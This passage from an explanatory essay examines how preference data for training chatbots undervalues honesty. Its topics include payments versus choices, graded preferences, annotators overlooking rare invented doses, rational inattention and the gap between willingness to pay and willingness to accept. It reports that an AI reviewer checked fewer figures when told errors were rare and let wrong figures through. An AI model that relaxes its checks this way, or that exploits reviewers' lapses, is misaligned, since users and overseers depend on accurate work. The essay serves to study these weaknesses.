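A model trained with payment data predicted payments on held-out pairs with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments contain information that choices lack. They are probably right, but the figure may exaggerate how much information payments add. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to make smaller predictions when payments are hard to predict, which lowers its error even if it has learned little about their size.

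A smaller experiment is more convincing because it tests the theorem directly. Annotators judged answers to three prompts, gave their payments, and then said which they preferred overall of two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on payments favoured the annotators' preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for payments and 33% for choices.

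In a simulation that used an existing reward model in place of people, training on the size of differences gave an average reward about 50% higher than training on choices. It did better after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after 14,000, so payments could be worth collecting even if they cost several times as much as choices.

The results with human payments and a full training run are more modest. Whitfill and Slocum used a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and compared the two methods on several measures:

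| Measure | Choices only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.3% | 33.7% |
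| MMLU | 56.7% | 56.4% |

As we would hope, training on payments reduced accuracy on style and raised it somewhat on substance. But both models favoured the preferred answer only slightly more often than chance, and the size of the gain depended heavily on how strongly training kept the model near its starting point. When that constraint was much weaker, the payment-weighted figures were 76% for the model trained on payments and 47% for the one trained on choices. When it was stronger, they were 28% and 23%. The score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, improved by more than half in relative terms, though both models lost nearly every contest. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and is the closest of these measures to honesty, the difference was 0.4 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that payments can shift training towards what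 annotators consider important, but not that they make a model more honest.

The amounts the annotators stated may also be wrong. Nobody paid anything, and people often say they would pay more than they really would. The annotators priced improvements, and might have asked for much more to accept a worse answer in place of a better one they already had. A loss is the more natural case to price for a property that users take for granted. On a small shared set, the annotators' judgements matched about 67% of the time.

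### Grades, agreement and response times

Many annotation forms already ask whether an answer is slightly or much better, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find this easier than giving exact values. The developer then has to turn the words into numbers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that earlier teams simply chose these numbers. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring an extra gap between the two answers' scores of 3 points for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and none for "negligibly better".

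Afsharrad and colleagues trained a model to learn the thresholds at which annotators move from one grade to the next. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time, compared with 16% and 49% for the best older method. For safety on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their method scored highest of six methods when they started from a Llama model, but nearly 12 percentage points below the best when they started from Mistral.

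A useless answer and a deadly one may both lose to a good answer by "significantly better", the highest grade, so grades may not show how much worse the deadly one is. Grades are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who were shown the same pairs a second time preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. People were more consistent when their first preference was stronger, as expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

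In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use the order of preference strengths without assigning them numerical values. Their method ranks comparisons by any available sign of strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger differences in score. It can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, so that a slow reader's response times aren't mistaken for doubt. They tested three signs of strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements of each pair. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points, and the method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the strength that annotators stated added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in reasons and other ratings.

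Agreement among annotators works best here, but it is another form of choice frequency and has the same weakness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, four annotators all choose the better answer 29% of the time when the difference in score is 1, 93% of the time when it is 4, and practically always when it is 100. Agreement can therefore distinguish a slight preference from a clear one, but hardly a clear preference from a vital one.

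A more direct approach is to ask annotators to compare the preferences themselves, such as whether it matters more to replace the invented dose or to correct the spelling. This supplies the comparison across prompts that the impossibility theorem shows is missing. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of differences determines the values up to their zero point and unit. The wording of the question matters. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the instructions for an AI annotator define a strong preference as one where the chosen answer is clearly better, so an obvious spelling mistake could still count as much as a wrong dose.

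Developers may not need much of this information. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the shortfall can be kept within a constant factor using a number of cardinal judgements that grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of options. They suggest that these judgements could be flags on especially poor answers, which would suit serious lapses well.

### Values that concern the whole model

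Even a perfect measure of size for every pair would miss some of what people want from a model, because some standards apply to its behaviour across many prompts. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study this for a single person who judges a whole decision rule by several priorities, each with its own weight. A chatbot is such a rule, since it assigns an answer to every prompt. For a priority with value $u$, the case for answer $y$ over answer $y'$ to prompt $x$ is

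$$\Delta = u(F_{x \to y}) - u(F_{x \to y'})$$

where $F$ is the chatbot's behaviour and $F_{x \to y}$ is the same behaviour with the answer to $x$ changed to $y$. If $\Delta$ is the same however the chatbot answers other prompts, Flanigan and Si call the priority perfectly separable. Comparisons can then measure it. If every priority is like this and the person can always decide, their model reduces to the Bradley-Terry kind.

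A low average failure rate is perfectly separable, because each lapse adds the same amount to it regardless of the others. If a chatbot answers a million prompts, each lapse raises its failure rate by one in a million. Equal failure rates for different groups of users are not separable in this way, because whether a lapse widens or narrows the gap between groups depends on how many lapses each group has already had.

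Suppose people ask a chatbot about paracetamol in English and in Polish. In each language it can give a long answer that warns about liver damage or a short one that doesn't. An annotator slightly prefers the short answer in English and the long one in Polish, because the short Polish answer reads awkwardly. Each of these preferences is worth 0.1 points to her, but it is worth 1 point to her that either both groups of speakers get the warning or neither does.

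| English answer | Polish answer | Style | Equal treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Long | Long | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Short | Long | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Long | Short | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the annotator judges the English pair, equal treatment favours the answer that matches the Polish one in length. She can't see whether the Polish one is short or long. If she gives both possibilities the same weight, they cancel, and she chooses the short answer for its style. For the same reason, she chooses the long answer in Polish. The developer then builds a chatbot that gives the winning answer in each language. English speakers never get the warning, Polish speakers always do, and the annotator gets 0.2 when she could have had 1.1.

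Her choices are the same as those of someone who doesn't care about equal treatment at all. Flanigan and Si prove that this holds whenever a priority is "perfectly inseparable", meaning that half of the possible backgrounds favour one answer and the other half favour the other by the same amount. Even with unlimited comparisons, the priority's weight could then be anywhere from zero to just below one.

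The proof assumes that the person treats all possible backgrounds alike. If the developer told the annotator that the Polish answer included the warning, she would choose the long English one. Exact cancellation must also be rare outside small examples. When the balance is slightly uneven, comparisons do reflect the priority, but the developer can misread it. Flanigan and Si describe someone who wants to divide two goods almost equally between two people but slightly favours one of them. That slight preference decides each comparison, so a learner that assumes separability gives the favoured person both goods, which is close to the worst outcome by the chooser's standard.

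A limit on the failure rate falls between these cases. If someone can accept one lapse in a thousand answers but no more, avoiding a lapse is never worse for her, so her choices can correctly favor the answer without one. But how much that lapse matters depends on how many others there are in the thousand. It matters greatly if there is exactly one other and not at all if there are fifty, so no payment or grade for a single pair can be right in both situations.

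One of Flanigan and Si's two proposals is to let people report that they can't decide. An ordinary choice shows only that one side outweighs the other, while indecision suggests that the two are close to balanced. An annotator who can't choose between a warm answer with a small error and a cold one without it has shown roughly how much warmth makes up for that error.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated people who weighed five features of candidates for scarce help. When these people were undecided but had to choose, they used a coin toss, their top priority or similarity to themselves. The weights learned from their choices were then off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost at most 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17 to 39% in the worst case. In a test where the simulated people were undecided fairly often and could say so,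 the total error in the learned weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. With forced choices it was 0.16, even though those choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real annotators might say they are undecided to save effort. The simulations also covered only separable priorities, so letting annotators report indecision would not recover the wish for equal warnings. To recover it, they propose asking people how the rule should behave, having them explain their choices as they go, and using the answers to interpret the comparisons. They have not tried this with people, and turning the answers into a formula is the difficult step. For example, someone who says that Polish speakers should not get a less safe chatbot may want equal failure rates, or may want a minimum standard for everyone and not mind if the chatbot is even safer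 for English speakers.

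## How annotators miss rare lapses

In the example so far, the annotator has noticed every invented dose she was shown. Real annotators will often miss some, and they have less reason to check as lapses become rarer. To check a dose, an annotator has to leave the chatbot's answer and find a reliable source. If every dose she has checked so far was right, she can expect to waste the effort.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a sensible person would spend checking a draft written by AI. Suppose a share $q$ of drafts contain an error, and a checker needs $t$ minutes on average to find one that is there. An error she misses costs $c$ minutes later, and an error she finds takes $R$ minutes to repair. Her expected total cost is lowest if she checks for

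$$V = t \ln\frac{q}{q^*}, \qquad q^* = \frac{t}{c - R}$$

minutes, and doesn't check at all when $q$ is below $q^*$. In Lijo's example it takes 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to clean up after one she missed, which puts the threshold at 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Time spent checking | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% |
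| 0.5% | None | 100% |

The checker behaves sensibly in every row. In the first two rows, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so readers are no worse off in the second. But a developer who hoped to learn from the errors the checker catches loses most of them in the second row and all of them in the third.

An annotator also has less at stake than this checker, because someone else will take the wrong dose. If a missed error meant losing 60 minutes instead of 600, checking would be worthwhile only when more than 10% of drafts contained an error.

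Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each business brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Interviews offer some evidence about people. One regular AI user in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

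### Attention as a cost

Wenqian Xing builds the cost of checking into the comparison itself in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. The starting point is rational inattention, an economic theory in which people choose how much information to gather and pay for each unit of it. An annotator begins with beliefs about the two answers, decides how closely to read, and picks the one that then looks better. Under the theory's usual measure of information, her best plan gives a simple formula for the log odds of choosing answer A over answer B:

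$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference, meaning the one she would see if she took everything relevant into account. The attention factor $\beta$ multiplies it, and falls as information becomes more costly. The default $\eta$ is her tendency to choose A before she has looked closely, which reflects her expectations and can also absorb such things as order and layout. With no default and an attention factor of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. (The derivation holds for one given state of the evidence. For average choices Xing uses the formula as an approximation.)

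Suppose response A is honest, response B contains an invented dose, and the true difference is 4 points. With full attention ($\beta = 1$), 98% of annotators choose A. If the dose looks plausible and is tedious to check, $\beta$ might be 0.05. The log odds of choosing A are then 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and only 55% choose it.

If two honest answers differ by 0.2 points in style, which everyone can see, 55% of annotators again choose the better one. Xing calls both pairs hard, this one because it is close and the painkiller pair because the difference is hidden. A Bradley-Terry model gives both the same small difference in score. If the answer with the invented dose is also friendlier, a default of 0.5 in its favour lowers the log odds of choosing the better answer to −0.3, so 57% of annotators choose the wrong dose.

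We might expect a chatbot's good record to lower the attention factor, but in this theory it changes the default. Suppose the friendly answer is better by 1 point when its dose is right and worse by 3 points when the dose is invented. Keep $\beta$ at 1 throughout and vary only how often doses are invented. Solving for the annotator's best plan gives:

| Friendly answers with an invented dose | Default towards the friendly answer | Invented doses she accepts |
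|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.2 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 29% |
| 1% | Unlimited | 100% |

When the dose is wrong less than about 3% of the time, her best plan is to take the friendly answer every time without checking, because she has learned that the dose is nearly always right. Checking is no harder in the last row than in the first, and she cares about the dose just as much.

### Wrong rankings from correct majorities

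Choices alone can't separate value from attention, and defaults add to the problem. Even if the honest answer about painkillers were worse by 4 points, 55% of fully attentive annotators with a default of 4.2 in its favour would still choose it. Xing proves that for any set of values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. More votes of the same kind or a larger reward model therefore can't identify the values. The developer needs some restriction on attention and defaults, or information about them from another source.

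Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three answers, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. B and C might be identical except for one false sentence, which makes the difference easy to spot, while A has a different structure and its advantages take more work to see.

| Pair | True difference | Attention factor | Annotators who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
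| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. The formula requires A's lead over C to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In the annotators' choices, A's lead over C is 0.4 in log odds, while the other two leads add up to 2.4. No set of scores can match both figures, and the best fit puts B ahead of A. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer B, the second-best answer, to A, the best, although most annotators chose A over B.

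Even when attention is uniform and the developer knows how low it is, the number of judgements needed to establish which answer is better grows with the inverse square of the attention factor. For a difference of 4 points in either direction, no default and at most a 5% chance of error, Xing's bound requires at least 82 judgements of the same pair when $\beta$ is 0.05 and at least 325 when it is 0.025. Since most datasets have a single judgement per pair, a developer may learn more from a few careful comparisons than from many hasty ones.

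### Two case studies

Researchers can check real votes for leads that don't add up, like those of A, B and C. Xing did so with 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds did not fit any set of scores, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). So no single score per chatbot fully explains the votes. The misfit is tiny, at 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that is noise. The evidence also weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

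The data pool many voters and prompts and include no measure of honesty or attention, so the result doesn't show that voters overlooked false claims. Voters who read every word could produce the same inconsistency if one chatbot is better at code, another is better at poetry, and different pairs were compared on different prompts.

The second case study, an older experiment, measures attention more directly but is less like evaluating chatbots. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgements of which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same true difference affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times contain information about the size of the difference that a single choice lacks.

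Response times may not help with hidden lapses. These participants knew exactly what to look for, but an annotator who never suspects the dose will choose the friendly answer as quickly as someone who found the comparison easy.

### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly with pictures. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. As Fleck and Mitroff recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

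Experts at work also seem to miss targets more often when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening workload over nine months, during which about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, though radiologists would presumably take more care with what seemed to be real patients.

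How rare something must be before people often miss it depends on the task. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game about spotting illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that people miss rare targets because they fail to see them. In their experiment, participants missed 10% of targets when half of the images contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. Other participants, who could press a key to correct their previous response, missed 4%, 10% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many misses were therefore slips by people who had got used to pressing "absent" within three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large radiology experiment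 that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Annotators work more slowly and can usually change their answers before submitting, so such slips should affect their judgments less.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a later meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports the effect but changes its interpretation. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias.

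The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks without such feedback, it disappeared or even reversed, so that people began to count milder cases as targets. Annotators rarely find out whether a choice was right, which makes it hard to apply the effect to them. An annotator who hardly ever sees a lie might instead start to count small exaggerations as lies.

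Other explanations would apply to annotation more easily. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention, and annotators' attention surely wanders too. People handling emails are also more likely to let an attack through when attacks are very rare, so the effect isn't confined to pictures. But none of these experiments varied how often one of two AI answers contained a lapse, so it is still an inference that rarity makes annotators overlook lapses. Comparing two answers side by side could make a wrong dose easier to notice than a tumour in a single image. But searchers know they are looking for a target, whereas annotators only have to say which answer is better.

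If the inference is right, missed lapses would greatly lower the fitted weight of honesty. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, honesty had a weight of 4 and style a weight of 1. Suppose annotators miss 30% of lapses, as the radiologists missed 30% of cancers, and choose at random in those pairs. They then pick the honest answer 84% of the time instead of 98%, and the fitted weight falls to about 1.6. If they miss half, it falls to about 1.05, and a lapse appears to matter about as much as a unit of style. Unlike the wide interval in the original example, this error would remain with unlimited data.

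### What people read and what they overlook

Annotators don't read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs so that it was legible only under the mouse pointer, and recorded how 300 people read it. The annotators paused on about 55% of the words in the answers. Readers naturally pass over words such as "the", so they did not ignore the other 45%. But they skipped more towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected (22 words on average) than in the one they chose (16).

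An invented dose in the last paragraph therefore has a better chance of escaping notice than one in the first. Agreement among annotators wouldn't reveal the problem, because those who agreed had covered no more of the text than those who disagreed. They had, however, more often gone back to reread something. (The blur may have changed how people read, and some complained that it slowed them down.)

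Eye tracking has so far been less informative about lapses. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people and found that they read preferred and non-preferred answers differently. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), researchers recorded gaze and mouse position about ten times a second while users compared chatbots. The researchers told users to ask non-factual questions, so the data can't show whether people look longer at a false claim.

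The closest evidence on missed errors comes from programming. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each do six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers did better, but more frequent users of AI agents did not.

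One comparison in this experiment resembles the low-prevalence effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution had come in between. A single correct solution may have relaxed them. But the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and hidden defects were not rare in this study. Whether a hidden defect came before or after the obvious failure also made no difference overall.

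Gaze also did not reliably indicate whether a defect would be resolved. Across all tasks combined, those with a resolved defect had fewer fixations per minute than those with a missed one. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other had more fixations per minute on the task with the defect they resolved.

### Time, expertise and AI assistance

Participants in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't prove that extra time would help, because fixing a defect takes time. In visual search, neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having them work in pairs helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised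 false alarms. Paying annotators for success may be more promising, since rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023).

Experts miss many errors even when reviewing an AI's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), they caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

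AI assistance helps mainly where the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. Assistance can also make people more likely to miss what the AI missed. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI tester's verdict found 25% of the video game defects it had overlooked, while people working alone found 35%. Testers who were also given background knowledge about defects found 36%.

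Annotators seem to miss rare lapses partly because checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an annotation experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Lijo's formula suggests that making checks quicker would help, for example by linking each dose to its source. If finding an error took one minute instead of five, a checker who faced errors in 1% of drafts would miss 17% of them instead of 85%, and would spend longer checking because it had become worthwhile.

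A written critique from another AI model could also make lapses easier to find by pointing to the suspect sentence. But if annotators treat critiques as the game testers treated the AI's verdicts, they will look less carefully at whatever the critique doesn't mention.

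## Paying to gain and being paid to give up an essential good

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators what they would pay to get the better of two answers, which is their willingness to pay (WTP). They could instead have asked how much money annotators would want in order to accept the worse answer. This is their willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take as compensation for losing or forgoing a good. WTA can be many times WTP for the same good, and the difference tends to be largest for goods that are hard to replace. We would expect both amounts to be a few cents if the worse answer contained only a misspelling. But an annotator might pay 20 dollars to avoid an answer with an invented drug dose and still refuse to accept it for 2,000.

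### Income times quality

Suppose a woman's well-being is her income multiplied by the quality of her town's water. Her income is 100 and the quality is 1, so her well-being is 100. A factory is about to reduce the quality to 0.01, which would lower her well-being to 1.

To prevent this she would pay until she was no better off than with the bad water, and to permit it she would need enough money to be as well off as she is now:

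$$(100 - \text{WTP}) \times 1 = 100 \times 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{WTP} = 99$$

$$(100 + \text{WTA}) \times 0.01 = 100 \times 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{WTA} = 9{,}900$$

Her preferences are perfectly consistent. She can't pay more than her income, but nothing limits what she would need in compensation. For small changes the two amounts nearly agree:

| Quality falls from 1 to | WTP to prevent the fall | WTA to permit it |
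|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 9,900 |

In the last two rows the water goes from bad to almost undrinkable. Her WTP rises by only 9, because she has hardly any money left to offer, while her WTA rises elevenfold.

Economists used to expect the two amounts to be close for most goods, since most of the changes they value affect a household's real income only slightly. Hanemann (1991) showed in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that this reasoning overlooks substitutes. He found that the gap depends on the income elasticity (how strongly demand for the good grows with income) divided by the elasticity of substitution (how easily other things can take the good's place). Both equal 1 in the water example, so it doesn't assume that water is unusually hard to replace.

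If money can replace the good perfectly, the gap disappears. Let well-being be income plus 100 times quality, as if the woman could buy equally good water elsewhere at a fixed price. The same fall in quality now costs her 99 whichever way we ask:

$$(100 - 99) + 100 = 100 + 1 \qquad\qquad (100 + 99) + 1 = 100 + 100$$

A survey that found a WTP of 99 therefore could not tell us whether the loss would take 99 or 9,900 to make good.

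The required compensation can also be infinite. Suppose extra money adds less and less to the woman's well-being and can never raise it above some ceiling, which is lower when the water is worse. If the water quality falls far enough, the ceiling drops below her original level of well-being. No sum would then compensate her, although she would still pay only a finite amount to prevent the fall.

### Who is entitled to what

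Whether to use WTP or WTA depends on what people have a right to. If the townspeople are entitled to clean water, the factory has to compensate them. If the factory is entitled to pollute, the townspeople have to pay it to stop. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) found that WTA was on average about seven times WTP in the studies it covered. At that ratio, about seven times as much land would stay undeveloped if the public held the development rights as if it had to buy them from landowners.

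Researchers mostly ask about WTP. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith find that most researchers are reluctant to ask about WTA even where it seems the more reasonable question, partly because they doubt the answers are reliable. The Alaskan oil spill survey also asked about WTP, so its estimate of 3 billion dollars may be much too low if Americans were entitled to an unspoiled coast.

The same question arises for honesty. If a user is entitled to honest answers, she should not have to pay for them, and her willingness to pay would understate how much a lapse harms her. Pairwise comparisons can't establish whether she is entitled to them.

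### The gap by type of good

Horowitz and McConnell collected 45 studies that had asked for both amounts, for goods as different as chocolates, hunting permits and nuclear waste sites. They give these average ratios of WTA to WTP:

| Type of good | Average ratio | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public or nonmarket goods | 10.4 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 | 59 |
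| Lotteries | 2.1 | 25 |
| Receiving something sooner or later | 2.0 | 39 |
| All | 7.2 | 201 |

We would expect this order from Hanemann's argument, since clean air is harder to replace than a pen. But a few extreme results raised the averages a lot. The median ratio was only 2.6, the highest was 113, and Horowitz and McConnell had already excluded a ratio of 2,858, which came from the first round of an experiment on contaminated food.

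But they suspect that the true average is even higher, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish experiments in which people demand enormous sums. They also left out a survey about safety in which 81% of respondents would not accept any amount. Some of those people may have been objecting to the question, but someone whom no sum could compensate would also refuse. Leaving the survey out therefore lowers the average for the kind of good where the gap matters most.

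*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found the same order but smaller gaps, with ratios of 3.3 overall, 6.2 for environmental goods and 5.1 for health and safety. It analysed the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces the influence of extreme results. Gaps were also smaller in more recent studies and in studies whose subjects had experience of valuing the good. For healthcare alone, 13 studies give an average ratio of about 1.6 to 1.9, though this is sensitive to how analysts treat answers of zero.

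The two large reviews disagree about whether better methods narrow the gap. Horowitz and McConnell found larger gaps with incentive-compatible procedures, in which people do best by stating their true value, while Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller ones. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods*, a study of wetlands in northern Quebec, argues that past results for public goods may partly reflect poor survey design. The order of the goods is therefore better established than the size of any ratio, and a developer would be unwise to apply the table's "ten times" figure to honesty.

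### Loss aversion and misunderstanding

Substitution can't explain everything in the table. A mug costs a few dollars and is easy to replace, so the two amounts should be almost equal. But in a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people given a mug wanted about 7 dollars to sell it, while people without one would pay only about 3.

They attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains, and the mug would be worth $G$ dollars as a gain. An owner who sells loses the mug, so she wants $\lambda G$ dollars. A buyer loses money, so he pays only $G/\lambda$. The ratio of WTA to WTP is therefore $\lambda^2$. Healthcare Economist (2024) reports a meta-analysis that found an average $\lambda$ of 1.955, which implies a ratio of 3.8, and an earlier one that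 found 1.31, which implies 1.7. The average ratio for ordinary goods, 2.9, lies between these two ratios.

For public goods and safety, a single $\lambda$ of this size is too small to explain the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. The model allows people to be more averse to losing some things than others, but it doesn't predict which things, whereas the substitution explanation does.

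Other economists suspect that subjects misunderstand the task. In a common procedure, the owner of a mug states the lowest price she would accept, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as hers. Her best strategy is to answer truthfully, because her answer doesn't affect the price she gets. But someone used to haggling may ask for more anyway, just as a buyer may offer less than the mug is worth to him.

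Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, combined anonymity, paid practice and extensive training in the procedure, and the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept disappeared for mugs. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, found that the same procedures still leave a gap for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied in *The Willingness to Pay* that experimenters can make the gap for goods such as mugs appear or disappear by changing their procedures.

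Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate the original result with similar training and practice but still found a gap for mugs, even among people who had made no clear mistakes in the practice lotteries. Misunderstanding may well contribute to the gap in some experiments, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

### Candy bars and safer lunches

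Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994) tested the role of substitutes more directly in an experiment with real food and 142 students, reported in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Buyers started with a small piece of candy and bid to exchange it for a full-sized candy bar. Sellers started with the bar and stated how much money they would want to swap it for the small piece. The auction used a rule under which people do best by bidding their true value, and the students repeated it five times.

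In the first round, buyers offered 40 cents on average and sellers asked for 51. This gap disappeared with practice, and by the fifth round the figures were 39 and 37 cents, close to the 40-cent difference in shop prices.

The same students then bid on their lunch. Buyers had ordinary food, with the usual small chance of contamination, and could pay for food that had passed strict tests. Sellers had the tested food and could accept money to eat the ordinary food instead. Everyone had to eat lunch before leaving with their money. After ten rounds, the students learned how likely the illness was and how bad it could be, then bid ten more times. In the last four rounds, buyers offered 55 cents on average to avoid the ordinary risk of salmonella, while sellers wanted $1.62 to take it. For another bacterium, *Campylobacter*, buyers offered 86 cents and sellers wanted $3.03.

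If confusion about the auction were the only cause of the gap, twenty rounds should have closed it for lunch, as five did for candy. Shogren and colleagues conclude that the gap persists because health has no close substitute. But their results are noisy. In the *Staphylococcus* group, the average asking price in the last rounds was 56 dollars with a standard deviation of 206, so a few people must have asked for huge sums. The experiment also doesn't rule out that people are simply more averse to losing safety than to losing candy.

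Some later tests give less support to loss aversion as the cause of the gap. If it is the cause, people who dislike losses more in gambles should show larger gaps between their WTA and WTP. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested this in surveys of 4,000 American adults, who both bought and sold lottery tickets with real money at stake. They found the usual gap in every sample but little sign that it was larger for more loss-averse people. They also cite two studies that did find the link, one of students at a selective university and one in Germany that used a physical object.

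Their data fit better with a theory in which people are unsure what a good is worth to them and act cautiously. Someone who thinks a wetland is worth between 20 and 200 dollars to her will pay at most 20 dollars for it but won't give it up for less than 200. The theory could also explain why experience narrows the gap, since people who have often bought and sold a good have a clearer idea of its value. Few people have had to put a price on a wetland or a chatbot's honesty.

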